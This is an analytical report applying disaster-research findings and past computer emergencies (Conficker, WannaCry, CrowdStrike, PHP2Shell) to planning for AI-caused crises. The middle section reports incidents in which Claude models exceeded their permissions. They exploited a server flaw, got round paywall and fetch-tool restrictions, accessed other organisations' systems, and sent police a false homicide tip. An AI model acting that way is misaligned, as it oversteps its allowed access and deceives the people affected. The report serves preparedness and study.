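Responders to chemical accidents already separate containment from relief, with a specialist crew stopping the leak while other people look after evacuated residents. The two tasks affect each other. Disconnecting an infected network may cut off a clinic, which creates more relief work, and shopkeepers may notice before the engineers do that the trouble has spread. But containment and relief need different people and skills, so a finding about relief may not apply to containment.

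### The case that the hazard matters little

In his 1994 paper on planning, Quarantelli wrote that four decades of research had found no significant differences in behaviour between natural and technological disasters. For example, he wrote, the same things persuade people to believe a warning and leave, whether the threat is a cyclone, a chemical spill, a tsunami or radioactive fallout. Hospitals also have much the same trouble sharing out patients, whatever caused the injuries.

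He expected these problems to recur because they arise from how people and organisations work rather than from the physical effects of a flood or earthquake. Someone who hears an alarming message wants to check it with a person they trust, and an agency that suddenly has to deal with dozens of strangers struggles to coordinate with them.

Quarantelli accepted that disasters differ, but he thought the important differences were in features such as speed of onset, length of warning, duration and scope. By that standard an earthquake and an explosion are alike, because neither leaves time to evacuate, while two chemicals may have little in common if one burns and the other pollutes. A planner could describe a payments failure in the same terms, as having no warning, wide scope, little physical destruction and an unknown duration. Quarantelli listed computer operations among the sources of new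 disasters that communities should start preparing for. He also allowed a general plan to contain special provisions for a particular hazard, such as how to decontaminate an area after a radiation leak, and a plan could cover containment of an AI system in the same way.

This is a strong argument for relief, because it explains why the findings should carry over. The claim about the evidence is less secure, because Quarantelli was writing mainly about disasters, set catastrophes aside, and had little experience of computer emergencies. The Disaster Research Center had also never accepted the distinction between natural and technological disasters, so its teams had less reason to look for differences between the two.

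That last point comes from *A Heuristic Approach to Future Disasters and Crises*, in which Quarantelli, Lagadec and Boin report that most other researchers later dropped the distinction too. Most of the some two dozen scholars who wrote about the definition of a disaster in two recent volumes did not mention it, because they had come to think that the social setting matters more than the hazard. But a community that can blame a company for its losses is in a different social setting from one that can blame only the weather.

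### Corrosive communities

Some sociologists kept the distinction between natural and technological disasters because of what they saw in the months and years after accidents. Freudenburg (1997), in *Contamination, Corrosion and the Social Order*, argued that technological disasters have more severe social effects than natural ones, partly because their harm is ambiguous. A family can see how high a flood rose on the kitchen wall, but after a toxic leak they may not know for years whether it has made them ill.

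A disaster with a technological cause can produce what researchers call a corrosive community. People are angry and uncertain, lose trust in institutions, withdraw from one another and go to court. They argue over blame while they wait for somebody to accept responsibility. Outside experts and contractors may run the recovery, which leaves residents feeling helpless, and other people may be slow to help because they are wary of contamination. The Durango Herald contrasts this with a town that rebuilds after a natural disaster and gains a sense of closure. Kai Erikson thought technological disasters were worth treating separately, as did Steven Picou and Duane Gill, who had studied the effects of the Exxon Valdez oil spill in Alaska.

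The two camps mostly studied different periods, so they disagree less than they seem to. Quarantelli's findings about mutual help come from the first hours and days, while corrosion sets in later. Quarantelli and colleagues acknowledge that disputes are inevitable after any disaster and that people commonly look for scapegoats during the recovery. The comparison of severity is also uncertain, because researchers interested in long disputes tend to study places that had one.

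In an AI-caused crisis, people would probably help each other at first, as they usually do in disasters, but become bitter sooner than they do after a flood. They could sue the developer, and perhaps a bank or a regulator. The harm could be unclear, because people might not know whether anyone had copied their medical records or whether a restored bank balance was correct. Containment could last for weeks, so lawsuits might start while engineers still needed the developer's help. However, outsiders would have less reason to stay away after a payments failure, because it does not contaminate land.

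### Crises without a site

Quarantelli came to think that some newer crises differ from the disasters he had spent his career studying. He, Patrick Lagadec and Arjen Boin called these newer crises trans-system social ruptures, because they jump from one social system to another. An early sign came in 1986, when Swedish officials measured radiation from the Chernobyl nuclear accident but could not find any source for it in their own country.

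Their two main examples are from 2003. SARS, a new infectious disease, travelled from rural southern China to Toronto, where hospitals virtually closed except for the most urgent cases. It killed at least 774 people worldwide. The SoBig F computer virus reached about 20 million email users in China, and at one point about three-quarters of the world's email messages carried it. From these and other cases the three scholars drew six features:

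- The crisis crosses national borders and moves between sectors, including from private to public bodies.
- It spreads very fast, and so does news of it.
- At first nobody knows where it started or what harm it will do.
- The number of possible victims has no geographical limit.
- Local communities have no obvious solution, so they cannot be the main place for planning and managing the response.
- New groups and informal links between people play an exceptionally large part.

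An escaped AI agent could show all six features. The fifth feature is the most serious challenge to the older findings, which come from towns that could do a great deal for themselves, but it applies mainly to containment. Toronto could not have stopped SARS in China, and no city can keep a computer virus outside its boundaries, but residents still need someone nearby to bring them food. The sixth feature supports the older research by extending the finding about emergent groups to crises without a common site. Organisations fighting SoBig F were uncoordinated at first but later formed an informal network to share information.

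The six features describe a pure type, so a real crisis may have only some of them. The three scholars also warned that disaster specialists tend to overstate the worst case, citing the mistaken forecast of computer failures at the start of 2000. The same warning applies to the features people now attribute to AI emergencies.

### Speed and late detection

An AI-caused crisis could unfold very quickly, because software can act in seconds. Lagadec (2021) argues that disaster management still plans for one event at a time, even when it claims to cover all hazards, while modern crises can feed one another and leave no time to react. Relief efforts have dealt with sudden onset before, though, since earthquakes also strike without warning. Much of the evidence on rescues by neighbours and slow responses by agencies comes from earthquakes.

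Late detection is a bigger departure from past disasters. People know when an earthquake has hit them, but an AI system can cause harm that nobody notices for months. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which the company published on 9 October, describes four kinds of behaviour by its Claude models:

- using a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
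- submitting a sensitive form on a real website
- getting round a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee
- using link-shortening services to evade the limits on a tool for fetching web pages

Some of the websites belonged to federal, state or local agencies in the United States. In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 was carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages when it came to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. It filled in the tip form and wrote that it might have information. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), its instructions forbade logging in, entering personal data and submitting anything destructive, but did not forbid submitting forms.

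Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved* (2026) reports that the model sent the tip on 18 July and that the police did not know about it until Anthropic told them on 7 October. They then found it in the site's records, marked as spam and never forwarded to officers. They criticised Anthropic for taking two months to detect and report it, although the two dates are nearly twelve weeks apart.

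A more serious case took longer to find. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company first searched about 141,000 records of tests and found three cases in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. That search missed some records, and in August staff found a fourth case, which dated from January. The company then widened the search to about 481 million records and used Claude to review the 9.2 million that a first scan had flagged. It found no further cases as serious as those four.

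These incidents weaken the finding that the people on the spot know first what has happened, even though Anthropic judged that the October cases had minimal effects and people would notice a blackout at once. The police had the false tip in their records but did not know what it was, and the evidence that explained it was in the developer's files. In a large attack, residents would know that the power was off, but perhaps only the developer or a security team could discover that an agent had been inside the grid's computers since spring.

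Late detection also complicates Quarantelli's advice to put an appropriate response ahead of a fast one. He thought getting valid information matters more than acting immediately, and that planners should even try to slow the arrival of helpers. This is still good advice for relief, but waiting to contain an AI agent could let it copy itself elsewhere. A sensible exception would be fast steps that are easy to undo, such as disconnecting a pump's controls from the internet while staff run it by hand.

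### Unclear cause

In its first hours, an AI-caused failure would probably look like an ordinary outage. Outages are common and usually have routine causes, so normalcy bias would be harder to overcome than in a flood.

Relief workers can do most of their job without knowing the cause. A diabetic who cannot pay for insulin needs it whether a criminal, an escaped model or a bad software update stopped the payments. The cause matters much more to the people trying to contain the crisis, and disagreement about it can divide responders.

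Quarantelli and colleagues describe sharp clashes after the Oklahoma City bombing of 1995 and the attack on the World Trade Center in 2001, when some responders wanted to close off a crime scene and others put the rescue of survivors first. In New York the dispute continued over how to handle the dead and clear the debris. A payments failure could produce a similar clash if investigators wanted to preserve an infected server as evidence and engineers wanted to wipe it and restart the service. The two attacks are a better guide to this kind of conflict than earthquakes, because nobody has to preserve evidence of who caused an earthquake.

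### Rare expertise

Neighbours save most of the people who survive in collapsed buildings because they are close by and lifting rubble needs little training. Living beside a data centre does not help someone find a runaway AI agent, and few people have the skills to do so. The finding that untrained survivors carry out most of the rescue therefore hardly applies to containing such an agent, although it still holds for checking on neighbours and sharing food.

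Nobody knows exactly how scarce the experts are. In *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework*, Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues (2025) propose measuring how well a country could cope with AI-related risks, partly by its supply of cybersecurity professionals. They suggest estimating that supply from the number of people in the country who use GitHub, a website where programmers share code. This is a loose measure, since most programmers are not security specialists. When they tried the framework on Australia, they could not find a cybersecurity index with usable detailed data.

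Experts can form new groups even when they are scarce, as they did in the informal network against SoBig F. Distance also hinders them less than it hinders a rescue crew, because a specialist in another country can examine a suspicious program within minutes of receiving it. However, some of the people who know a model best work for the company that may be to blame for the crisis, a problem that seldom arises with the best-qualified rescuers after a flood.

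### Lost communications and fallbacks

In past disasters, broken equipment was seldom the main obstacle to communication, because most of it survived and people found substitutes. That was partly because the damage was local. If a storm destroys a town's telephone exchange, amateur radio operators and the networks of neighbouring towns still work. An attack that disabled phone and internet services across a country could remove most of the substitutes at once. The evidence from Facebook groups and VaccinateCA would then be of little use, and Mayschoß, which held its meetings in a church, would be a better guide.

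Tegan Maharaj, an AI researcher with a background in ecology, proposed fallbacks for this kind of failure in a short talk, Maharaj, in *Disaster Preparedness for AI Safety*. They include:

- "AI-free safe zones", both physical and online
- back channels between people, and a working human backup for whatever AI systems do
- more diverse decision-makers, to reduce the risk that a like-minded group overlooks something important
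- decentralised management of resources, with several layers of redundancy
- warning systems, drills and quarantine procedures

Maharaj wants these measures at every scale, from households to countries, and welcomes a patchwork of them. For instance, a clinic could keep paper records while the city around it kept a radio network. Maharaj also chose measures that carry little risk, unlike some technical safety research, which can make AI systems more capable or help people misuse them.

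Maharaj also connects containment with relief, doubting that anyone would use an off switch for an AI system without backups, because the economic cost would be too high. If a hospital, a port and a payment network all depend on a model, the official with the power to switch it off has to weigh an uncertain danger against certain harm to patients and shoppers. The decision is easier if staff can run those services by hand for a week, so preparing for relief is part of preparing for containment.

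Maharaj made these proposals in a talk of a few minutes and reported no test of them. They would also cost money every year, since a human backup works only if staff practise the job without the software. But they fit Quarantelli's preference for general preparation, because a clinic that can work on paper will also manage better after a storm.

### An adversary that adapts

Researchers distinguish consensus crises, in which nobody wants the damage to grow, from conflict crises, such as riots and terrorist attacks, in which at least one party does. Quarantelli and colleagues include most natural and technological disasters in the consensus group. Open looting occurs in riots, and what hospitals do varies more in conflict crises. Attackers, unlike floods, may also change or delay their plans in response to countermeasures.

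The finding that people help each other in disasters should largely hold during an AI-driven attack. The evidence on looting comes largely from riots, in which residents are in conflict with each other. An AI agent or a foreign hacker is more like the outsiders who attacked Lower Manhattan in 2001, when boat crews rescued strangers all day. One researcher, Fischer, has argued that people behave much the same after terrorist attacks as after other disasters.

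The case for openness is weaker if an adversary could read what volunteers publish. Dynes wanted an open system in which many people share information and make decisions, and VaccinateCA published nearly everything it learned. Volunteers could safely publish a list of open pharmacies, but a list of water companies that had not yet repaired a flaw would help the attacker. Containment teams would need to check who was joining them and keep some of their work private, which would give an advantage to people who already know each other.

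An escaped model may fit neither group. Fortune reports that Anthropic attributes most of the behaviour in its October report to "persistence", in which Claude cannot complete a task as given and works round a restriction instead of stopping. Such a system may not be trying to make matters worse, but it can still find a way past a barrier. Responders would have to contain it as they would an adversary, even if the event was legally an accident.

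### Convincing false messages

Disasters have always produced rumours, but AI systems could produce many more false messages and make them appear to come from a mayor, a bank or a relative. The false murder tip was a crude example, because the model wrote that it recalled seeing "someone matching the description" when, as Bot Mutiny notes, the police page gave no description of the killer. Anyone who compared the tip with the page could have spotted the mistake, but a more convincing message might have taken detectives away from other work.

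People tend to check a warning with others before they act. This slows evacuation in a flood, but in an AI-caused crisis it would also help protect them from fake evacuation orders. Checking face to face protects people much better than checking by phone or online, where the reply may also be fake. Field studies of older disasters cannot show how often AI-generated messages would fool people, because the false messages in those disasters came from other people and usually spread by word of mouth or through the news.

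Quarantelli's advice on how to write a warning should still apply in an AI-caused crisis. The US National Weather Service once asked him why the public paid too little attention to its messages. He replied that the warnings were at fault because they were technically correct but full of jargon, and the service eventually changed some of its wording. Engineers announcing that a model's "weights" have leaked would repeat the mistake, because most residents need to know whether to boil their water and when shops will accept cards again. If residents could no longer trust their phones, someone would have to deliver this information door to door, as the youth group in Mayschoß did with its leaflets.

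## How volunteers and agencies responded to large computer emergencies

Several large computer emergencies had no physical site, and an AI-caused crisis might not have one either. Most of the people fighting these emergencies did not own the affected machines. AI systems caused none of them, but the most recent, in October 2026, comes closest to an AI-caused crisis because researchers using AI tools helped find the flaws behind it.

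### Conficker, 2008 to 2009

Conficker was a worm, a program that copies itself between computers without anyone opening a file. It appeared in November 2008 and spread through a Windows flaw that Microsoft had fixed a month earlier, so at first it infected computers whose owners had not installed the fix. By some estimates it had infected 15 million computers at its peak (Schwartz, 2011, *Conficker Group Offers Roadmap For Stopping Worm*). The infected computers formed a botnet, a network of machines that one person can control.

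Each infected computer used the date to calculate a list of domain names (website addresses), then tried to contact them for instructions. The worm's author only needed to register one of that day's names and put instructions there. But anyone who had worked out the calculation could also predict future lists, so a few security researchers began registering the names first.

These researchers joined with Microsoft, rival security firms and ICANN, which coordinates the world's domain names, in what became the Conficker Working Group. Schwartz puts its size at 15 people. No government had appointed them, and none could give the others orders. Microsoft also offered a $250,000 reward for information leading to the arrest of the worm's author, who responded to the blocking by changing the calculation.

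| Version | Names on each day's list | Domain endings used | Names each computer tried |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, November 2008 | 250 | 5 | 250 |
| B, December 2008 | 250 | 8 | 250 |
| C, March 2009 | 50,000 | About 110 | 500 |

Buying 250 names a day at about $10 each would cost roughly $900,000 a year, and buying 50,000 a day would cost more than $180 million. The group therefore asked the registries, which manage the domain endings, to block the names free of charge. Most ran national endings, such as Germany's, and did not have to obey ICANN. The group had only a few weeks to persuade more than 100 of them before the new lists came into use on 1 April.

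Each computer tried one percent of the daily list, so in a botnet of five million, about 50,000 machines would have tried any one unblocked name that day. Blocking could also harm bystanders, because some names on the lists already belonged to somebody. *KYE Conficker*, a technical analysis published by the Honeynet Project, a volunteer research group, examined these collisions in the April lists.

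The US Department of Homeland Security supported The Rendon Group's review of the effort, *Conficker Working Group* (2011). According to iTnews' *Conficker Working Group identifies successes and failures*, the review concluded that the working group's biggest success was keeping the author from gaining control of the botnet, and its biggest failure was its inability to clean the infected computers.

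ICANN's *Conficker Summary and Review* shows the limits of this success. The March version also let infected computers pass updates directly to one another, which blocking domain names could not prevent. In April a further version became active on machines that already had the worm. This version deleted itself in May but left the direct connections in place. The worm's author never launched the huge attack that many people feared, but nobody knows how much the group contributed to that.

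Blocking a name did not remove the worm from the computers trying to contact it. The group could see which internet connections were contacting the blocked names, but usually only the internet provider could identify the customer. Many owners had no reason to act because their computers still worked. The worm also blocked security websites and switched off Windows updates. Removing the worm remotely would have meant breaking into other people's computers, which is a crime in most countries.

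Dark Reading's *Combating Conficker* (2011) reported that millions of machines still had the worm. Senki's *Conficker Working Group*, an archive of the group's documents, includes an undated count of more than 12,000 networks with daily infections. The volunteers could do a great deal through a few dozen cooperative organisations, but they had no comparable way to reach the millions of owners of infected machines.

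### WannaCry, May 2017

WannaCry spread much faster. It was a worm that encrypted a computer's files and demanded a ransom to unlock them. It began spreading on the morning of Friday 12 May 2017 through another Windows flaw, which Microsoft had fixed two months earlier, and reached about 150 countries.

Marcus Hutchins, a 22-year-old British security researcher who was on holiday that week, got a copy of WannaCry from a friend and saw that it contacted an unregistered domain name. He registered the name for about $10 that afternoon. He routinely registered such names for his job because doing so lets researchers count infected machines. He did not yet know that WannaCry stopped before encrypting anything if it got a response from that domain. Other researchers helped confirm this within hours.

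Hutchins needed nobody's permission, which is unusual in computer emergencies, because anyone could buy the domain name without accessing anyone else's computer. But buying it did not unlock any files, and it protected a computer only if that computer could reach the domain. A cautious network manager might well have removed this protection by blocking an odd address that ransomware was contacting.

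During the WannaCry ransomware attack of 2017, Marcus Hutchins, a researcher then known online only as MalwareTech, discovered that a web domain he had registered stopped the malware from spreading. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre, the government's technical agency for such attacks, had not found this, but it had the official standing that he lacked. It told network managers not to block the domain, published Hutchins's account on its website and advised the organisations affected.

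Britain's National Health Service (NHS) had to handle the relief. NHS England declared a major incident at 4 p.m., within minutes of the name being registered, and used its existing plans for general emergencies. According to the National Audit Office, which examines British public spending, the attack disrupted at least a third of the NHS trusts in England. Hospitals and clinics cancelled an estimated 19,000 appointments, and patients in five areas had to travel further for emergency care.

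The health department also had a plan for a cyberattack but had not tested it with local organisations, and at first it was unclear who should lead the response. Some local staff reported the attack to the police and others to different NHS bodies. Many had lost email or shut it down as a precaution, so they used personal phones and WhatsApp. This supports Quarantelli's preference for generic plans, because the NHS could use the general plan at once while staff were still working out who should lead.

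Less than three months later, FBI agents arrested Hutchins in Las Vegas over banking malware he had written years earlier. He pleaded guilty, and a judge sentenced him to time served. An agency that had checked his past before accepting his help might have turned him away. But his discovery was safe to use because other researchers could verify it.

### The CTI League, 2020

In March 2020, as hospitals filled with Covid patients, four security specialists founded the CTI League to protect health organisations from hackers. CTI stands for cyber threat intelligence, the work of tracking attackers and their methods. The founders vetted applicants and soon had about 1,400 members, including police and other officials, in more than 70 countries. The members worked through a shared chat service.

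The League reported in April that it had helped take down more than 2,800 malicious websites and similar assets, and had found more than 2,000 weaknesses in the systems of health institutions. Its members depended on hosting companies to remove fake websites and on hospitals to repair their own servers, so much of their work was finding someone who could act and giving them evidence they would believe.

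These figures come from the League itself and count its activity, so they don't show how many hospitals escaped an attack because of it. Ransomware gangs still hit several American hospital groups that autumn. The League is better evidence that a group of strangers can grow to more than a thousand members within weeks and still check who is joining. It could do so partly because many security specialists already knew each other or had worked for well-known firms. Its founders also had a clear group to protect and faced no blackout.

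### CrowdStrike, July 2024

The CrowdStrike outage was an accident, so it is the nearest example of a failure in software that essential services depend on. CrowdStrike sells a security program that runs deep inside Windows. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, the company released a faulty update that made computers crash, then crash again whenever they restarted. It withdrew the update 78 minutes later, but Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million computers had already gone down. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, hospitals postponed operations, and emergency call centres in several American states had trouble.

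CrowdStrike had full authority over the update and contained the problem in little over an hour. Recovery took days because a crashed computer could not receive the corrected version. Somebody usually had to go to the machine, start it in a special mode and delete one file. If the disk was encrypted, they also had to type in a 48-digit recovery key. At 15 minutes each, 8.5 million repairs would take more than two million hours. The actual total was probably lower, since some machines recovered after repeated restarts and Microsoft released a tool that sped up the repair.

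Ordinary IT staff did most of this work. They swapped instructions online, and staff at the Australian branch of the accounting firm Grant Thornton turned the recovery keys into barcodes so they could scan them instead of typing them. Outside volunteers could offer advice but rarely do the repairs, because companies had good reason not to give strangers their recovery keys. Meanwhile, criminals set up websites offering fake fixes. By 25 July about 97 percent of the affected computers were working again.

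Organisations that suffered the same fault recovered at different speeds. Most American airlines were close to normal within a day or two, but Delta cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days. Delta blamed CrowdStrike and the large number of Delta systems that ran Windows, while CrowdStrike and Microsoft blamed Delta's technology and its refusal of their help. Whichever side is right, the length of the disruption depended heavily on conditions inside each organisation that no outside responder could have changed that week.

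### PHP2Shell, October 2026

About 70 percent of websites use the programming language PHP, according to CNA's *Websites go dark worldwide as AI exposes critical security flaws* (2026). PHP2Shell refers to two flaws in PHP that could let an attacker run code on a server without a password. The main dates come from the PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026), Constantin's *A structural failure* (2026) and Arghire's *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (2026).

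| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2024 | A PHP developer finds the first signs of one of the flaws, but the team cannot agree on a repair |
| 11 August 2026 | The security firm Calif and OpenAI separately report that attackers could exploit it |
| 17 October | First attempted attack on record |
| 20 October | The flaws' identification numbers leak online, and Calif publishes a video of its attack by mistake |
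| 21 October | PHP releases the fixes, a day earlier than planned |

The delay lasted two years partly because the security team decided by consensus. Every proposed repair had a drawback, such as breaking older programs or forcing changes on many outside add-ons, and the team feared choosing wrongly, so work stopped and restarted for months. Nobody had yet found a practical attack, and other bugs seemed more urgent. The PHP Foundation, which funds some of the developers, called the delay "a structural failure" and said the team was moving to majority decisions.

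In August, Calif was auditing PHP under an OpenAI programme, and the Foundation was using AI tools from Anthropic and OpenAI to scan the code and check reports. From 11 August the Foundation made the repair its top priority. The Foundation coordinated privately with other organisations and kept the vulnerability secret for about ten weeks. The aim was to get fixes to the largest hosting companies before attackers knew what to look for (Whittaker 2026, *PHP had a rough week for security*). WordPress.com could therefore tell customers on release day that their sites were already safe (Stewart 2026, *Your WordPress.com Site Is Protected Against PHP2Shell Vulnerabilities*).

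After the leak, the Foundation waited until the next day to publish the fix because distributors were still preparing versions that ordinary users could install. A volunteer, Ondřej Surý, prepared installable packages, according to EconoTimes' *PHP’s Emergency Fixes Highlight Reliance on Limited Security Staff* (2026). On the day the fix was published, many operators first had to find out whether they used PHP and then how to tell whether the fix had worked, according to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026).

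Government agencies in Britain, the EU and the United States advised organisations that could not install the fix immediately to consider going offline. The British government ordered dozens of official websites offline, and the BBC and local councils also took precautions (McElroy, 2026, *UK orders dozens of official websites offline after flaw warnings*). The Netherlands shut its government portal and DigiD, the residents' login for public services, and Finland shut down all its government's public online services (林, 2026, *PHP脆弱性、海外では“政府サイトごと停止”も オランダの電子認証やWikipedia関連サービスなどにも影響*).

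The Wikimedia Foundation took several systems offline until it could repair them, which temporarily kept some users from reaching parts of Wikipedia (阿利恩 Alion (2026), in *PHP2Shell漏洞衝擊 維基媒體預防性下線部分系統、Wikipedia一度無法存取*, relaying the BBC). All these bodies had authority over their own systems and could act within hours. Their precautions interrupted public services, so a government that uses them in a longer crisis will also need to give people another way to reach those services.

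Agencies had to decide whether to stay offline using uncertain information about the attacks. By 26 October researchers had recorded more than 50,000 attempted attacks from over 600 addresses in 70 countries. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reports that 35 attacks had worked against decoy servers, which a researcher had deliberately configured to favour the attacker. Nobody had reported mass exploitation. Palo Alto Networks, a large security firm, linked an attack on a European government agency to PHP2Shell on 23 October but withdrew the claim two days later.

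The danger was real, since the security firm Trail of Bits had an attack that, according to its chief executive, worked against ordinary servers. The firm did not publish it. Whittaker attributes the mild outcome to careful disclosure, but also to luck, because the flaws were hard to exploit. In the second week, the security practitioner Sanabria thought that none of the public attacks worked, and hoped that the alarm had at least helped technicians get support for urgent repairs.

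Two days after the fixes came out, somebody disclosed another flaw that could give attackers control of a server, and PHP was still preparing the update for it on 19 November (Arghire, 2026, *PHP Readies Critical Security Updates to Patch Another RCE Flaw*). On 23 November, Arghire reported on phpAfterShell, a vulnerability that reopened the original line of attack (*phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path*).

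Accounts of the damage differ. Ferreira (2026), in *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago*, described an exploit that "ravages servers", which does not fit the late October reports. Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, was still asking on 3 December whether the industry had overreacted. The lack of mass attacks cannot settle the question, because it would look the same if the precautions had worked, if the flaws had been too difficult for most criminals to exploit, or if attackers were hiding inside some servers.

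### The repair bottleneck

AI tools have made security flaws much easier to find, but people still have to check each report, write a repair that does not break anything else, and persuade others to install it. Between 1 July and 21 October 2026, PHP's security team published 15 vulnerabilities and worked through more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicates or impossible to reproduce. The team uses AI to help sort reports, but a person makes every decision and works on every repair.

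Anthropic keeps a public ledger of flaws its AI models have found in other people's software. Infosecurity Magazine reported in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (November 2026) that VulnCheck, a security firm, had counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and another 4,866 reported to maintainers, which means about four percent were marked as fixed. That share may understate the repairs, because some reports were probably recent and a maintainer might fix a flaw without anyone updating the ledger. But even if five times as many had been fixed, nearly four in five would remain unfixed.

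Many maintainers of free software may be unpaid, as Surý was for his work on the PHP packages. In an AI-caused crisis, a government might learn of hundreds of urgent flaws at once and find that the only people who understand the code have other jobs. Volunteers with general programming skills could test repairs, prepare packages and answer routine reports, leaving maintainers free for the work only they can do. The volunteers would need to know the project and its maintainers beforehand.

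A fix also helps only once people install it. Fixes for the flaws behind Conficker and WannaCry existed before either worm appeared. Sanabria notes that PHP also runs inside old home routers, storage devices and office equipment, whose owners may not know it is there. A city could prepare by listing what software each of its services depends on and who can switch each one off. Such a list would have saved many operators several hours on 21 October.

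### The cases by arrangement

Most of the cases combined several arrangements, so the table shows the ones that did most of the work.

| Case | Main arrangements | First to act | Who had authority | Still undone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conficker | Improvised group that became a set of liaisons | Security researchers | Registries over names, owners over computers | Cleaning millions of machines |
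| WannaCry | Improvisation, then a general emergency plan | One researcher, for containment | Owners, including each hospital | Unlocking files, restoring care |
| CTI League | Vetted volunteers recruited during the crisis | The founders | Hosting companies, police, hospitals | Stopping ransomware |
| CrowdStrike | Each company's own staff and procedures | CrowdStrike | CrowdStrike over the update, owners over computers | Days of manual repair |
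| PHP2Shell | Private liaison, then official precautions | Researchers and PHP developers | PHP's security team over the fix, operators over websites | Updating neglected systems |

Improvisation worked best where a skilled person could act without anyone's permission, for example by buying an unregistered domain name. Repairing a crashed airline computer required the airline's permission. Liaisons were most useful where a few organisations could protect many others, as the registries did in 2009 and the large hosting companies did in 2026. Their weakness is that each person added to a private group could leak its information, as happened with PHP. ICANN's review lists trust among the positive lessons of Conficker, but the need for trust also limits how many people such a group can admit.

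Formal authority produced the fastest precautions, including the British order to take sites offline and CrowdStrike's withdrawal of its update. It was much less useful in recovery, when somebody had to deal with each computer separately. None of the five cases involved a reserve team recruited in advance, because the CTI League recruited its members after the pandemic had begun. The closest substitute was organisations' existing staff, who did most of the recovery work after both WannaCry and the CrowdStrike outage.

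### What a handful of incidents cannot settle

Luck played a large part in the cases that people remember as victories for volunteers. NotPetya, a destructive program that spread in June 2017, six weeks after WannaCry, used the same Windows flaw. It had no domain name that a researcher could register to stop it, so someone as skilled and quick as Hutchins could have done little for its victims. The American government later estimated the damage at $10 billion. The shipping company Maersk had to reinstall 4,000 servers and 45,000 computers, which took its staff and contractors about ten days.

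Five incidents are also too few to establish that an arrangement is reliable. If each emergency had a 30 percent chance of ending in catastrophe, all five would still avoid it about one time in six, assuming they were independent and alike, which they were not. Nobody can rerun Conficker without its working group or PHP2Shell without the private warnings, so it is hard to tell how much each outcome was due to the response and how much to a weak threat. A bad outcome would also not have proved that the arrangement was wrong.

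The threats in these emergencies also adapted little. Conficker's author made one large-scale change in response to the blocking and then did little with the botnet, and CrowdStrike's faulty update could not adapt. An AI agent that kept looking for new routes might have forced the registries to repeat their work every few days, which no volunteer group has had to do.

Most phone and internet services also kept working throughout all five emergencies, so responders could reach each other from the start. Hospital staff who lost email could still send messages on their own phones, security researchers met in chat rooms, and IT staff found repair instructions online.

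## The four arrangements compared in one scenario

An invented scenario can include a widespread loss of phone service and a reserve team, both of which the five computer emergencies lacked. It shows which arrangement could reach each task first and how much that depends on the assumptions, but it proves nothing about a real crisis.

### An invented scenario

At 8 a.m. on a Monday, card terminals stop working across a region of one million people. AI agents have spread through the company that processes most of the region's card payments and into the region's largest mobile operator. By noon, most mobile calls, texts and data connections have also failed. Electricity, water, radio and some fixed internet lines still work. Nobody yet knows whether the cause is a fault, a criminal or a model that has escaped from its developer. The agents keep reaching new systems until somebody cuts them off.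 The scenario ends at 8 a.m. on Thursday, after 72 hours.

These events are milder than the attack AI executives described to Curi, which could also cut off power and water. Planners already work with a three-day period. A Dutch payments forum chaired by the central bank advises shops to keep enough change for three days of outages, according to ABN AMRO's *NFPS advice*.

The nearest real case is the attack on Kyivstar, Ukraine's largest phone company, on 12 December 2023. Hackers got in through an employee's account, and subscribers lost mobile service and internet access for two days. *Ukraine telecom cyberattack one of 'highest-impact' hacks of the war* (Antoniuk, 2023) reported that the attack also disrupted air raid sirens, some banks, cash machines and card terminals. Ukrainian officials had nearly two years' experience of wartime attacks by then, so a region at peace would probably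 respond more slowly.

Suppose the region has one version of each arrangement. Its residents and technicians can improvise. It has a formal emergency plan, and the law lets an official order a company to disconnect its systems. It can call on a reserve team modelled on ALERT, with 40 members in several countries who have promised to start work at two days' notice. It also has liaisons at the payment processor, the mobile operator, the bank regulator, the main supermarket chain, the hospitals and the city. The liaisons have met each other and keep a printed list of contacts and street addresses.

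### Seven tasks

The times in the table count from the first failed card payment. They are rough estimates from earlier cases, except for the reserve team's start, which is part of the scenario.

| Task | Who could do it, and how soon | Earlier evidence |
|---|---|---|
| **Diagnose the cause** | Liaisons in 1–4 hours, by getting several companies to check their logs; improvisers the same day, from public traces; reserve team from hour 48, if the companies let it in | Volunteers found traces of rogue agents within hours but could not identify most of their owners |
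| **Isolate systems** | Owners' staff in 1–4 hours, under a formal plan or an official order; liaisons the same day, by asking other companies to block connections | Kyivstar switched off its network; registries blocked Conficker's domain names |
| **Warn the public** | Formal plan in 4–8 hours, by radio and loudspeaker; improvisers the same day, door to door | Loudspeakers in Ukraine; leaflets in Mayschoß |
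| **Keep food and medicine moving** | Formal plan at once, if shops can take cards offline; improvisers from the first hour, on credit; liaisons on day 1, between banks, shops and pharmacies | Offline card schemes in Denmark and Switzerland; VaccinateCA's calls to pharmacies |
| **Check on isolated people** | Improvisers from the first hour; formal plan on day 1, from clinics' patient lists | Neighbours do most of the early rescues after earthquakes |
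| **Correct false messages** | Improvisers at once, face to face; liaisons within hours, by confirming facts with the companies; formal plan within hours, if residents know the official channel | Britain's cyber agency vouched for a stranger's discovery about WannaCry |
| **Advise ministers** | Formal plan in the first hours, through existing advisers; reserve team from hour 48, in more depth | British academics reviewed Covid papers within days of release |

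The reserve team does not rank first in any row. A local team with a set meeting place would do better, because its members could start checking on people that morning.

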